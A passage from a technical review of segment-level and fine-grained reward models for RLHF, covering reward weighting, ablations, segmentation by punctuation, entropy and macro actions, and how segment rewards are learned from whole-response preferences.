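The models' ROUGE scores are within one point of each other and hardly distinguish them, except for ChatGPT, which scored only 40.92 when given the instructions and one example. Wu and colleagues read ChatGPT's answers and found them mostly concise and factual, but without the background needed to clear up ambiguous questions. Asked when the Rams went to St. Louis, ChatGPT answered in one sentence that the team moved in 1995 and kept the name St. Louis Rams until 2015. The Fine-Grained RLHF answer first explained that the Rams are a professional football team, then mentioned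 Cleveland in 1936 and Los Angeles in 1946 before St. Louis. Many people would prefer ChatGPT's answer. Its low score mostly reflects how its style differs from that of the human-written answers in the data set.

### Changing one weight

Relevance and completeness resemble precision and recall, two standard measures for search engines. Precision is the share of the returned material that is useful, and recall is the share of the useful material that was returned. Suppose the passages contain four facts that a good answer needs. An answer that gives only two of them has perfect precision but 50% recall, while an answer that copies eight facts, including all four, has perfect recall but 50% precision. A model that does not reliably pick out the needed facts can raise precision by writing less or recall by writing more.

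The training curves show this conflict. For the first 250 steps, the relevance reward rose quickly and the completeness reward fell. Then both reversed and eventually settled at a balance. Factuality rose throughout.

The weights decide where the balance lies. Wu and colleagues kept factuality at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3, and trained policies with three different relevance weights:

| Setting | Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
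|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| Long | 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

The lengths are presumably in tokens. For a question about when France joined the American Revolutionary War, the short model's answer covered French supplies from 1775 and the alliance of 1778. The medium model's answer added that Britain declared war on France in March 1778, and the long model's answer also included the treaties that prompted the declaration. Wu and colleagues read the answers to 30 questions and found this pattern in 24 of them.

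Longer answers are more factual here because T5-large wrote them largely by copying from the passages, and copied sentences are usually true. A strong relevance reward discourages copying and encourages direct answers, where this model invented most of its false details. The factuality reward model probably strengthens the link between length and factuality, because it tends to reject sentences that rephrase the passages. The link might not hold for a model that answers in its own words, since each extra sentence is another chance to make a mistake.

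Adjusting the answers through the reward weights is an advantage over using a single preference score, where the annotators' balance between brevity and detail is fixed in the data. But each setting needed its own PPO run, and the weights interact in ways that are hard to predict. For example, raising the relevance weight to get shorter answers would also have made more of them false.

### Removing one reward model

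Wu and colleagues also trained policies with one of the three reward models missing. These results are from the development set:

| Reward models | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 43.13 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 44.29 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179 |
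| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 43.61 | 94 |

The relevance model was the main thing that kept answers from growing in this setup. Without it, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens, close to the limit of 200, and three quarters of the sub-sentences failed the relevance check. The policy had learned to copy large parts of the passages. Both the completeness reward and the factuality reward encourage this, the latter because it adds up over sentences. If sentences stayed about the same length, the longer answers earned nearly 50% more factuality reward than the normal ones, although the share of sentences that passed the factuality check fell from 82.5% to 77.1%.

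By contrast, removing the factuality model made answers short and direct, and only 64% of sentences passed the factuality check, fewer than before PPO. One test question asked how much it cost to raise the Costa Concordia, a cruise ship that sank off Italy in 2012. The passages give only the total cost of the disaster, about $2 billion including compensation and scrapping. The policy trained without the factuality reward gave $2 billion as the cost of raising the ship, while the policy trained with all three rewards correctly described it as the total.

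The completeness model made the least difference. Without it, answers were slightly shorter and more relevant, and they still scored higher on completeness than the starting model's. The factuality reward may have partly made up for its absence, since it also favors answers that draw on the passages.

Using all three reward models added only about 1% to the training time compared with preference RLHF, though it took more memory. Designing them is the larger burden, because someone has to choose the error categories, segment sizes and weights again for each new task. These tables show how badly a policy can behave if one of the reward models is missing.

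### Reuse in multi-objective training

Later researchers used QA-FEEDBACK mainly because its rewards conflict. Multi-objective alignment is meant to produce a range of models that balance goals differently, so that users can choose one. Running PPO separately for each balance takes a lot of compute.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, replaced PPO with a method called MODPO. It extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without sampling new responses or using a value model. For QA-FEEDBACK, they combined the workers' overall preferences with one of the three error categories at a time. If $w$ is the weight on the preferences and $r$ is a reward for, say, factuality, the loss on a pair is

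$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w}\,\Delta_\pi - \frac{1-w}{w}\,\Delta_r\Big)$$

$\Delta_\pi$ measures how far the policy has shifted toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, relative to the starting model. $\Delta_r$ is the preferred answer's factuality reward minus the rejected answer's. With $w = 1$, the second term disappears and the loss is ordinary DPO. If people preferred the less factual answer, $\Delta_r$ is negative, which lowers the loss, so training pushes less strongly toward that answer.

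Zhou and colleagues report that MODPO matched or outperformed existing methods on question answering and a safety task, using a third of the computing resources of multi-objective RLHF. But MODPO's loss uses only one reward per answer for each goal, so it keeps the separate error categories of Fine-Grained RLHF but not the information about where the errors are.

*Bone Soups* kept PPO and the three released reward models, and reduced the number of training runs by averaging the parameters of finished models. An earlier method, Rewarded Soups, trains one model per reward and averages those. The ablations above suggest why this could go wrong, because a policy that trains on only one of these rewards may become very bad at the others. *Bone Soups* instead trains each model on a mixture in which one reward dominates. Suppose one model trains on 70% factuality and 30% relevance, and another on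 the reverse. For a user who wants 60% factuality, the merged model takes a share $\lambda_1$ of the first model's parameters, where

$$0.7\,\lambda_1 + 0.3\,(1-\lambda_1) = 0.6$$

which gives $\lambda_1 = 0.75$. (This $\lambda_1$ has nothing to do with the $\lambda$ in PPO.)

The main measure was hypervolume, which is larger when a set of models offers better combinations of two scores. For factuality and relevance, it rose from 0.28 with Rewarded Soups to between 0.33 and 0.35 with Bone Soups, depending on the mixture. For completeness and relevance, it rose less, from 0.82 to between 0.83 and 0.89. The scores again came from the reward models used in training. GPT-4 provided some additional judgments, but there was no human evaluation. *Bone Soups* used a model larger than T5-large (Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters) only for a chat assistant and for summarization, with different reward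 models.

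## Where should a segment begin and end?

A good segment is long enough to judge and short enough that one score fits all of it. Wu and colleagues cut answers at punctuation because their annotators mostly agreed on which sentences and sub-sentences contained errors. Most preference data contain no error marks, so researchers have to find boundaries some other way.

### Punctuation

A sentence splitter cuts text at certain characters, and the choice of characters determines what counts as a sentence. When Yin and colleagues trained a sentence-level reward model to compare with their own method, they cut at commas, colons, semicolons and line breaks as well as full stops, so many of their "sentences" were clauses or list items. For mathematical reasoning, a common unit is the step that ends with a blank line. *ConfSpec* (2026), a method for making reasoning models faster, uses this unit because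 current models already lay out their reasoning that way.

Splitting text at punctuation takes very little computation and produces pieces that people can easily read and label. It works if each piece contains one idea, but often that isn't the case. Cutting at every comma splits "1,000" in two, while a long sentence without commas can contain both a true claim and a false one. *Adaptive Segment-level Reward* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect." The sentence is true, but the part before the comma is false.

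They also trained a reward model on sentence-by-sentence ratings of chat responses. On general tasks it was less accurate than a model trained on whole responses, especially when the input was long or the sentences carried little information. That result reflects the difficulty of rating single sentences as well as the choice of boundaries.

Another weakness of punctuation in reinforcement learning is that the policy controls it. If most sentences earn a positive reward, the policy can raise its total by writing the same content in more, shorter sentences. Wu and colleagues' relevance reward had this problem because an extra comma could create another sub-sentence.

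### Fixed lengths and grammatical phrases

In MA-RLHF, Chai and colleagues group tokens into macro actions. This is an older term in reinforcement learning for a series of small actions that the algorithm treats as one decision. They compared four rules for ending a macro action:

- **Fixed length.** A new macro action starts every $n$ tokens, usually 5.
- **Random length.** The lengths 2, 3, 5 and 10 each occur three times in shuffled order. Together they cover 60 tokens, and the rest of a longer response becomes one macro action.
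- **Grammar.** A parser arranges the response into a tree of phrases within phrases. The program works down the tree until it reaches phrases of fewer than five tokens, and attaches single tokens such as punctuation marks to the macro action before them.
- **Perplexity.** A macro action continues as long as each new token lowers the perplexity of the response so far. A token that is more surprising than the average up to that point starts a new one.

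Fixed and random lengths ignore meaning and can split a word. The grammatical rule works only on text that the parser can handle, and the parser's tokens have to line up with the language model's. When the tokens did not line up, Chai and colleagues used ordinary PPO instead.

MA-RLHF has no segment-level reward model. The usual reward model still scores the complete response once, and the KL penalty still applies to every token. The difference lies in how PPO computes the advantage. Chai and colleagues average the value model's predictions over the tokens of each macro action $\omega_\tau$, and then treat the macro action as a single time step:

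$$\bar V_\tau = \frac{1}{|\omega_\tau|}\sum_{t \in \omega_\tau} V(s_t), \qquad \delta_\tau = R_\tau + \gamma \bar V_{\tau+1} - \bar V_\tau$$

Here $R_\tau$ is the sum of the rewards inside the macro action. These rewards are only KL penalties, except at the end of the response. Generalized advantage estimation then runs over macro actions, and all tokens in a macro action share the same advantage. In the published formula, PPO also clips the probability ratio of the macro action as a whole, but the published code clips each token's ratio separately, so the tokens share only the advantage.

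Grouping tokens into macro actions reduces the number of steps between early tokens and the final reward. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and five-token macro actions, a token 100 places before the end of the response is 20 steps from the end instead of 100. This raises the weight of an unexpected final reward at that token from about 0.006 to $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$.

The reported gains are largest in summarization. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, reached a reward of 1.41 when summarizing Reddit posts, compared with 0.84 under ordinary PPO. It took 1,700 updates to match the score ordinary PPO reached after 3,700. In a test on 50 posts, people preferred its summaries 74% of the time, and those of the larger Gemma-7B 69% of the time. In dialogue, the figures were 52% and 56%. On a programming test, a 7B model solved 9.5% of problems on its first attempt instead of 7.0%. Gemma-7B's summarization reward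 rose from 1.90 to 2.47. Chai and colleagues report this as a 30% improvement, but such percentages mean little because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary.

Some of the gain may come from hyperparameter settings rather than grouping. Chai and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$ for both methods. Ordinary PPO with $\lambda = 0.99$ would give the final reward a weight of $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ at the same distance, almost the same as with five-token macro actions. Chai and colleagues also lowered the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.01 to stabilize the 7B summarization run. If the ordinary PPO run kept the stronger penalty, that could explain part of the difference in reward.

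The tests of different lengths fit this explanation. Every macro-action length tested beat single tokens, and treating the entire summary as one macro action earned the highest reward in summarization. But GPT-4 judged that five-token macro actions best balanced relevance, coherence and consistency. In one published example, a post asks for advice about an overweight cat. The model trained with the whole summary as one macro action answered in a single run-on sentence, which said that a second cat was the same weight as the first and also a normal weight.

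The choice of rule made surprisingly little difference:

| Rule | Summarization: reward | Summarization: preferred to PPO by GPT-4 | Dialogue: reward | Dialogue: preferred to PPO by GPT-4 | Programming: first attempt correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 1.40 | 78% | 1.55 | 58% | 5.45% |
| Grammar | 1.37 | 78% | 1.64 | 62% | 5.56% |
| Perplexity | 1.27 | 72% | not reported | not reported | 5.26% |

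These results are for the 2B models, with fixed lengths of 5 tokens for text and 10 for code. Splitting by token count worked about as well as splitting by grammar, and splitting by the model's uncertainty did worst wherever Chai and colleagues tested it. However, the reward model in MA-RLHF never scores a fragment, so a badly placed boundary does little harm. A method that gives each segment its own reward may depend more on where the boundaries are.

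There is some evidence that where a text is cut off affects how accurately a reward model scores it. In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave partial responses to a reward model trained on complete ones. The reward model was more accurate on responses cut off where the language model was uncertain about the next token than on those cut off after a fixed number of tokens.

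### Next-token entropy

Li, Wang and colleagues used these uncertain points to generate responses piece by piece, rejecting pieces with low scores. Yin and colleagues adopted the same boundaries for training segment-level reward models. The entropy of the starting model's next-token probabilities measures how uncertain the model is:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s_t)\, \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s_t)$$

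The sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A new segment begins at token $t$ if the entropy $H_t$ is above a cutoff. Entropy is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one token and $\log m$ when it divides the probability equally among $m$ tokens. With natural logarithms, a cutoff of 1.75 corresponds to about six equally likely tokens.

Yin and colleagues assume that a phrase is easy to continue once it has begun, and that the start of the next phrase is harder to predict. Suppose a user asks about the course of the Rhine. Here is a possible answer, with invented entropies and each word counted as one token:

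> The (1.2) Rhine (0.2) rises (1.9) in (0.3) the (0.6) Swiss (0.9) Alps (0.1) and (1.7) reaches (2.3) the (0.5) North (0.6) Sea (0.1) near (1.8) Rotterdam (0.7)

| Cutoff | Segments |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 segments of one token each |
| 1.5 | The Rhine / rises in the Swiss Alps / and / reaches the North Sea / near Rotterdam |
| 2.0 | The Rhine rises in the Swiss Alps and / reaches the North Sea near Rotterdam |
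| 1000 | the whole answer as one segment |

The lower cutoff produces sensible phrases but leaves "and" as a segment of its own. The higher cutoff produces two larger statements but puts "and" on the wrong side of the boundary. Yin and colleagues used two extreme cutoffs, 0 and 1000, to build their baselines. Entropy is practically always above 0, so a cutoff of 0 gives a token-level reward model. A cutoff of 1000 gives an ordinary whole-response model, because entropy is only about 11.5 even under complete uncertainty over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

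They tested cutoffs of 1.5, 1.75, 2.0 and 2.25 on Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. A cutoff of 1.5 produced weaker chat models, which they attribute to segments too short to be complete in meaning. The other three cutoffs did much better, with average segments of 10 to 22 tokens, so the method seems to tolerate quite different lengths. They tested no setting between 2.25 and the whole response, so it is unclear how long segments can get before results suffer.

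Yin and colleagues equate 10 to 22 tokens with "about 3 to 7 words", which can't be right for ordinary English. At three quarters of a word per token, 10 to 22 tokens is about 8 to 16 words. They measured the lengths in tokens, so the mistake is probably in the conversion to words. If so, their segments are closer to clauses than to short phrases, and may not be much shorter than the comma-separated "sentences" of their baseline.

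The right cutoff also depends on the model. Yin and colleagues used 1.75 for the Phi models and 2.0 for Llama 3 8B. Li, Wang and colleagues used 3.0 for an older Llama model and 2.0 for Mistral 7B. They recommend adjusting the cutoff until each response has 5 to 10 segments. They also end any segment that becomes too long, for example at 32 tokens.

Reasoning models have needed further changes. *Believe Your Model* (2026) tested an entropy cutoff of 0.672, roughly the entropy of a choice between two equally likely tokens. The resulting steps were much too short, so the researchers set a minimum length of 200, but they still preferred to cut at blank lines. *PRPO* (2026) replaces the cutoff with a ranking. It takes the five tokens with the highest entropy as possible cuts and discards any within 10 tokens of an earlier cut. This works for any model without adjustment, but no response can have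 more than six segments, so the segments of a 12,000-token solution would average at least 2,000 tokens.

### Does high entropy mark a boundary of meaning?

High entropy sometimes marks the start of a new segment. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, found that the tokens with the highest entropy often connect two parts of an argument, such as "however", "thus" and "because". Tokens with the lowest entropy tend to finish a word or part of a sentence. Yin and colleagues assume this pattern.

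But a model can also be uncertain because there are several ways to say the same thing. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most tokens used to plan the next stage of a solution were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were used for planning. Many of the others reflected a choice of wording. New phrases are much more common than new stages, so well over 10% of high-entropy tokens probably mark a useful boundary.

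Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, recorded where such cuts fall. Their rule is slightly different. It uses the probability of the token the model chose, and cuts at the 2% of tokens where this is lowest. In mathematical solutions, 29% of the cuts were at conjunctions and only 2.7% at line breaks. Mathematical expressions contained less than 4% of all tokens but 21% of the cuts. In programs, 80% of the cuts were in comments, mostly where a comment gave a plan for the lines that followed.

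A cut in the middle of a calculation may be useful for assigning rewards even though it does not separate two ideas, because it marks a point where the solution could have gone another way. For this purpose, the probability of the chosen token has an advantage over entropy. If the answer about the Rhine had said "Swiss Andes", the entropy before "Andes" would have been as low as before "Alps", since the model was almost certain "Alps" would follow. The entropy rule would place no boundary there, but the rule of Liu and colleagues would.

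An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that a trained reward model can still work with imperfect segment boundaries. They used two reward models to pick the best of 64 solutions to school mathematics problems. Scoring the solutions at low-probability tokens led to the right answer for 90.5% of problems with one model and 85.8% with the other. Scoring at five random positions gave 90.2% and 87.0%. Both models were trained on steps that ended at low-probability tokens, so the experiment does not show that random boundaries would be good enough for training.

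### What happens as the policy changes?

During PPO, the policy writes new responses, and the frozen starting model cuts them into segments. This takes little extra computation because PPO already runs the starting model on every response to calculate the KL penalty. It also prevents the policy from moving the boundaries just by becoming more confident. Reinforcement learning often lowers a policy's entropy, so if the policy cut its own text at a fixed entropy cutoff, the segments would tend to get longer during training.

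The boundaries can still move as the policy's text changes. If the policy develops a style that is unfamiliar to the starting model, entropy may stay high in the middle of phrases and split them. Repetition should have the opposite effect, because language models predict repeated text confidently, so several repeated sentences could merge into one long segment. In both cases, the reward model has to score segments unlike those it was trained on. PPO also adds up the segment rewards, so a change in the number of segments can change the total even if the quality stays the same.

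The KL penalty limits this drift. Some mismatch also exists before PPO begins, because the reward model's training data came from many public collections and the starting model had to split text that other models or people had written. Yin and colleagues report average segment lengths for the trained policies. Measuring these lengths both before and after PPO would show how far the boundaries had moved. Updating the model that splits the text during training would not be simple, because the reward model would then need retraining on the new segments.

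### Jumps in token reward

Li, Xiong and colleagues set segment boundaries using the reward for each token, which usually comes from a reward model. A token whose reward differs sharply from the previous token's is a "pivot token" and starts a new segment. Training then uses only the segments with rewards above a baseline $b$ in a preferred response, and only those at or below $b$ in a rejected one. For example, training should no longer make a correct quotation less probable just because the rest of the answer was bad.

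Token rewards are noisy, so small fluctuations around the baseline $b$ would create many tiny segments. Li, Xiong and colleagues therefore add a neutral zone. A token counts as good only if its reward is above $b + \delta$ and as bad only if it is below $b - \delta$, where $\delta$ sets the width of the zone. The idea comes from the Schmitt trigger, an electronic switch with two thresholds. A Schmitt trigger keeps its previous state between the thresholds, whereas their formula leaves neutral tokens out of training.

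They justify segments of intermediate size with an estimate of the total error. If $c^2$ is the noise in each segment's score, the error for $K$ segments is

$$K c^2 + E_1 + E_2 + \dots + E_K$$

$E_k$ is the sum, over the tokens in segment $k$, of the squared difference between the token's true reward and the segment's reward, so it is large when the segment mixes good and bad tokens. The noise term grows with the number of segments. Suppose five tokens have true rewards of 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1. Treating them as one segment with an average reward of 0.2 gives an error of $4.8 + c^2$. Cutting after the third token gives $2c^2$, and scoring every token separately gives $5c^2$. The cut reduces the error if $c^2$ is below 4.8, and further cuts only add noise.

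In practice nobody knows the true token rewards, so Li, Xiong and colleagues have to place the boundaries using the same noisy token scores they consider too unreliable for training. Their bee example shows another difficulty. A reward model that processes text from left to right scores "fruit" before it reaches "which is incorrect", so it will probably still give "fruit" a low reward.

They tested the method on Qwen2-7B, an Alibaba model, with PPO, DPO and a form of rejection sampling. Three annotators and GPT-4 judged responses to 1,000 held-out prompts. Adding the new method typically raised the share of wins against the original model by about 10 percentage points, to 86% at best. Average scores on 12 standard tests, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge, rose less:

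| Training method | Ordinary version | With adaptive segments |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| PPO | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Rejection sampling | 78.6% | 80.5% |

The original model averaged 79.5%, so ordinary PPO had made it slightly worse. More than 40% of the average gain with PPO came from one programming test, HumanEval, where the score rose from 56% to 63%.

These experiments support removing text that conflicts with the overall verdict, but they provide little evidence about whether pivot tokens make good boundaries. The published formulas keep or remove a token based only on whether its reward is above or below the thresholds. A jump in reward that doesn't cross a threshold creates a new segment without changing what the model learns, and filtering the tokens one by one would give the same result.

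## How can segment rewards be learned from comparisons of whole responses?

Most preference data record only which of two responses a person liked better, but a segment-level reward model can still learn from them. The model scores every segment, a formula combines the scores into one number per response, and training raises that number for the response the person chose and lowers it for the other. Individual segment scores can't be checked against these data, because people compared only whole responses.

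### Scoring the parts, training on the whole

Yin and colleagues write the reward for segment $j$ as a function of the prompt and the response up to the end of that segment, here $r_\phi(x,y,j)$. An aggregation function combines the rewards of all $L$ segments into a score for the response. They use the average:

$$e_\phi(x,y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} r_\phi(x,y,j)$$

This average then takes the place of the whole-response reward in the Bradley–Terry loss.

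Suppose a user asks why leaves turn yellow in autumn. Here is a pair with invented rewards, in which the chosen response has three segments and the rejected one has two:

| Response | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Chlorophyll breaks down (1.2) | as the days get shorter, (0.3) | which reveals yellow pigments. (0.9) | 0.8 |
| Rejected | Leaves change colour (0.6) | because it is autumn. (−0.2) | | 0.2 |

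The difference of 0.6 gives the chosen response a 65% probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.44. The gradient pushes each segment reward in the chosen response up by $0.35/3 \approx 0.12$ and each one in the rejected response down by $0.35/2 \approx 0.18$. The push is the same for every segment within a response, so the reward model can learn only from other pairs to separate "as the days get shorter" from the more informative phrases around it.

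### What each aggregation function assumes

The choice of aggregation function is an assumption about what makes a response good. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares four such functions for token rewards. Earlier work in robotics used the sum, which makes sense for a robot that should stay upright as long as possible. The sum is a worse fit for summaries, which don't get better just by getting longer, because the paper keeps token rewards between 0 and 1 and so an extra token can never lower the total.

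Their alternatives are the average, a soft maximum and a soft minimum. The soft maximum of the token rewards $r_1, \dots, r_T$ is

$$C\,\beta \log \sum_{t=1}^{T} \exp(r_t/\beta)$$

where $C$ is the average length of the responses under comparison and $\beta$ is a temperature (unrelated to the KL penalty). The soft minimum replaces $\beta$ with $-\beta$. They also multiply the average by $C$, to keep it on the same scale as the sum.

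To show the effect of length, Yang and colleagues compare responses of 5 and 15 tokens, where every token has a reward of 1. They calculate the sum and the average. The other two rows follow from their formulas with $\beta = 2$, the value in their experiments.

| Function | A good response has | Score for 5 tokens | Score for 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | a lot of good material | 5 | 15 |
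| Average | good material throughout | 10 | 10 |
| Soft maximum | a few excellent parts | 42.2 | 64.2 |
| Soft minimum | no bad parts | −22.2 | −44.2 |

The soft minimum favors short responses under Yang and colleagues' formula, although they say that length does not distort it. The soft maximum favors long responses. A reward model can partly avoid a sum's length bias by giving weak tokens rewards near 0. This doesn't work for the soft maximum, because a token with a reward of 0 still adds $\exp(0) = 1$ inside the logarithm.

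Yang and colleagues tested the functions on two tasks. In one, a small language model wrote five-token prompts that helped another model classify reviews and news articles. They expected the soft maximum to do well because a single key word, such as "Category", can make a prompt work. Its accuracy was 83.3% on news topics, compared with 82.8% for the average, and 91.2% on one of the two review data sets, compared with 92.6% for the average. These gaps are within the variation between runs. With $\beta = 2$ and responses of equal length, the soft maximum is almost the same function as the average, so the test was very unlikely to show a difference.

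The other task was summarizing news, where lengths vary. On the CNN/DailyMail data set, the average gave a ROUGE-1 score of 40.94, the soft minimum 40.78, the sum 40.70 and the soft maximum 39.98. The order was the same on a second data set. The differences are small but larger than the variation between runs. The soft maximum, which scored lowest, also has the bias toward length that is hardest to avoid.

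Yin and colleagues chose to average segment rewards after looking at their training data. In one example, the question is which trees live longest. The chosen response names bristlecone pines and gives their age as about 4,000 years, while the rejected one is about climate and soil. They conclude that chosen responses have better average quality. But the example fits a maximum just as well, because a couple of key phrases make the chosen response better. Their ablations vary several other parts of the method but not the aggregation function.

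Averaging also means that a true but minor detail lowers the score of an excellent answer, even if the reader would have been glad to have it. PPO then maximizes the sum of the segment rewards rather than their average. Two segments worth 1.0 each have a higher average than five worth 0.6 each, but a lower sum (2 against 3), so the policy may learn to write the response that the reward model ranks lower.

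### Many segment rewards fit the same preferences

Even with the right aggregation function, comparisons of whole responses do not determine the segment rewards. Take the sum, and let $\Phi_j$ be any number that depends on the text up to the end of segment $j$, with $\Phi_0 = \Phi_L = 0$. Then the rewards

$$r'_j = r_j + \Phi_j - \Phi_{j-1}$$

have the same total as before, because every $\Phi_j$ in between cancels. In the chosen response above, $\Phi_1 = -1.2$ and $\Phi_2 = -1.5$ turn the rewards 1.2, 0.3 and 0.9 into 0, 0 and 2.4. That is an ordinary whole-response reward, paid at the end, and it fits every comparison exactly as well.

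*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that comparisons of complete trajectories leave this freedom open, even with unlimited data and people who choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. It also proves that comparisons of fragments of any length, down to single steps, remove it. The missing information can therefore be obtained in principle, but only by asking people about parts of responses.

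How the total reward is split among segments does not change which policy is best, because the splits differ only by potential-based shaping, which Fine-Grained RLHF also uses in its detoxification rewards. The split still matters in practice, because assigning the segments rewards of 0, 0 and 2.4 does not speed up learning.

Averaging adds a more harmful ambiguity. If every segment reward rises by 1, the two averages in the example become 1.8 and 1.2, but the difference is still 0.6, so the loss does not change. Under PPO, however, each additional segment now earns one point more, which favors long responses. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves a similar result for tasks that can end early, where two reward functions that differ by a constant can predict identical preferences but have different best policies. With an averaging reward model, the preference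 data therefore do not determine whether adding a segment should raise the total reward, and the rescaling of rewards before PPO has to determine this instead.

### What narrows the choice

The reward model uses the same parameters for every pair, so it can't fit each pair with a separate set of segment rewards. If a stock phrase such as "I hope this helps" appears equally often in chosen and rejected responses, the updates that raise and lower its reward roughly cancel. If repeated sentences appear mostly in rejected responses, training lowers their reward in all responses. Training on many pairs therefore favors rewards that depend on recurring features of the text.

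The model also processes text from left to right, so a segment's reward can't depend on what comes later. For example, the model can't lower the reward for an opening sentence because of a particular mistake three sentences later. But a segment's reward can still reflect the text before it. A reward model could fit the preferences by outputting, at the end of each segment, its current estimate of the quality of the whole response. After a strong opening, this estimate would stay high even through a weak middle, so PPO would reward the opening again at every segment.

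Yin and colleagues offer two color-coded examples as evidence that the learned rewards are meaningful. In an answer about Buddhism, their segment model gives higher rewards to key phrases, while a token-level model often rewards only fragments of words. In an answer about earthquakes that ends by repeating one sentence about tectonic plates, the segment model gives the repetitions consistently low rewards, while the token model still gives some of their tokens high ones. The segment model evidently responds to context, since it gives the same words lower rewards when they are repeated. But a running verdict on the whole response would also drop once the text started to repeat itself, so the example doesn't show whether the model has learned to judge each segment or to keep a running verdict. The evidence is also weak because there are only two examples, and the researchers chose them.

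Yang and colleagues ran a more systematic ablation on a summarization task, where the learned rewards set the weight of each token of a human-written summary in supervised training. When they replaced the token rewards with a single learned reward per summary, the average ROUGE score fell from 32.6 to 31.7 on CNN/DailyMail and from 23.7 to 22.6 on the other data set. The division of credit among tokens therefore carried some useful information, although the preferences came from an automatic metric rather than people.

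### Swapping the reward models

Yin and colleagues also tested whether a segment model is needed. They trained one kind of reward model and used it as the other. The table gives results for Phi-3-mini on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer. The win rate is corrected for the judge model's bias toward long answers.

| Reward model | Rewards in PPO | Win rate | Characters per answer |
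|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | none | 18.89% | 1,473 |
| Whole-response | at the end | 27.05% | 2,164 |
| Whole-response | for every segment | 14.39% | 691 |
| Segment | at the end | 27.15% | 2,079 |
| Segment | for every segment | 31.05% | 2,257 |

Scoring segments with an ordinary reward model, trained to score only finished responses, left the policy worse than before PPO. Its answers shrank to less than half their original length, which suggests that many of the mid-response scores were negative and the policy learned to avoid them by stopping early. The policy kept its knowledge, averaging 70.7% on six standard tests, including mathematics and general knowledge, compared with the starting model's 70.8%.

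In the opposite swap, the segment model supplied only its average score at the end of the response, and the policy did about as well as with an ordinary reward model. Learning segment rewards had not made the model better at scoring whole responses, so any gain from the segment model in this experiment came from giving rewards throughout the response.

### Rewarding the change after each sentence

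If a score in the middle of a response reflects all the text so far, an obvious remedy is to subtract the previous score. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, do this for sentences. A small neural network called SaT splits the response, and a special marker goes at the end of each sentence. If $u_j$ is the reward model's score at the $j$th marker, sentence $j$ earns

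$$\hat r_j = u_j - u_{j-1}$$

where $u_0$ is the score of the prompt alone. This has the same form as the toxicity reward of Wu and colleagues, but here the scores come from preference data.

Adding up these differences with equal weights would defeat the purpose. The sum telescopes to $u_L - u_0$, and $u_0$ cancels because both responses have the same prompt, so only the final score would matter. The result would be an ordinary whole-response model. Qiu and colleagues therefore learn a weight for each sentence:

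$$e_\phi(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} w_j \hat r_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_j)}{\sum_i \exp(q^\top k_i)}$$

The vector $q$ represents the complete response, and $k_j$ represents the text up to the end of sentence $j$. A sentence gets more weight if the text up to that point already resembles the complete response. Suppose the score starts at 0 and is 1.0, 0.8 and 1.6 after the first, second and third sentences. Each sentence's reward is the change in score, so the rewards are 1.0, −0.2 and 0.8. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the response scores 0.54. The middle scores now affect the loss, which creates training pressure to make them sensible. But the weights are also unknown, so the model has to learn both the scores and the weights from the preference data.

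Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 preference pairs, and tested it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses:

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response | 92.3% | 61.0% | 77.0% | 81.8% | 78.0% |
| Token | 94.7% | 55.7% | 70.7% | 84.4% | 76.4% |
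| Sentence | 95.0% | 61.8% | 77.2% | 88.9% | 80.7% |

About two thirds of the gain over the whole-response model comes from reasoning. The sentence model was also better at picking the best of 32 answers to AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-4o judged its picks better than the generator's default answer 62.1% of the time, versus 58.2% for the whole-response model's picks. Unlike Yin and colleagues' segment model, the sentence model was therefore a better judge of complete responses.

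They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with REINFORCE++, a relative of PPO without a value model, and ran both swaps. These are the win rates of the full sentence method on AlpacaEval, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Sentence method against | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 79.1% | 62.0% |
| Whole-response rewards | 58.5% | 51.4% |
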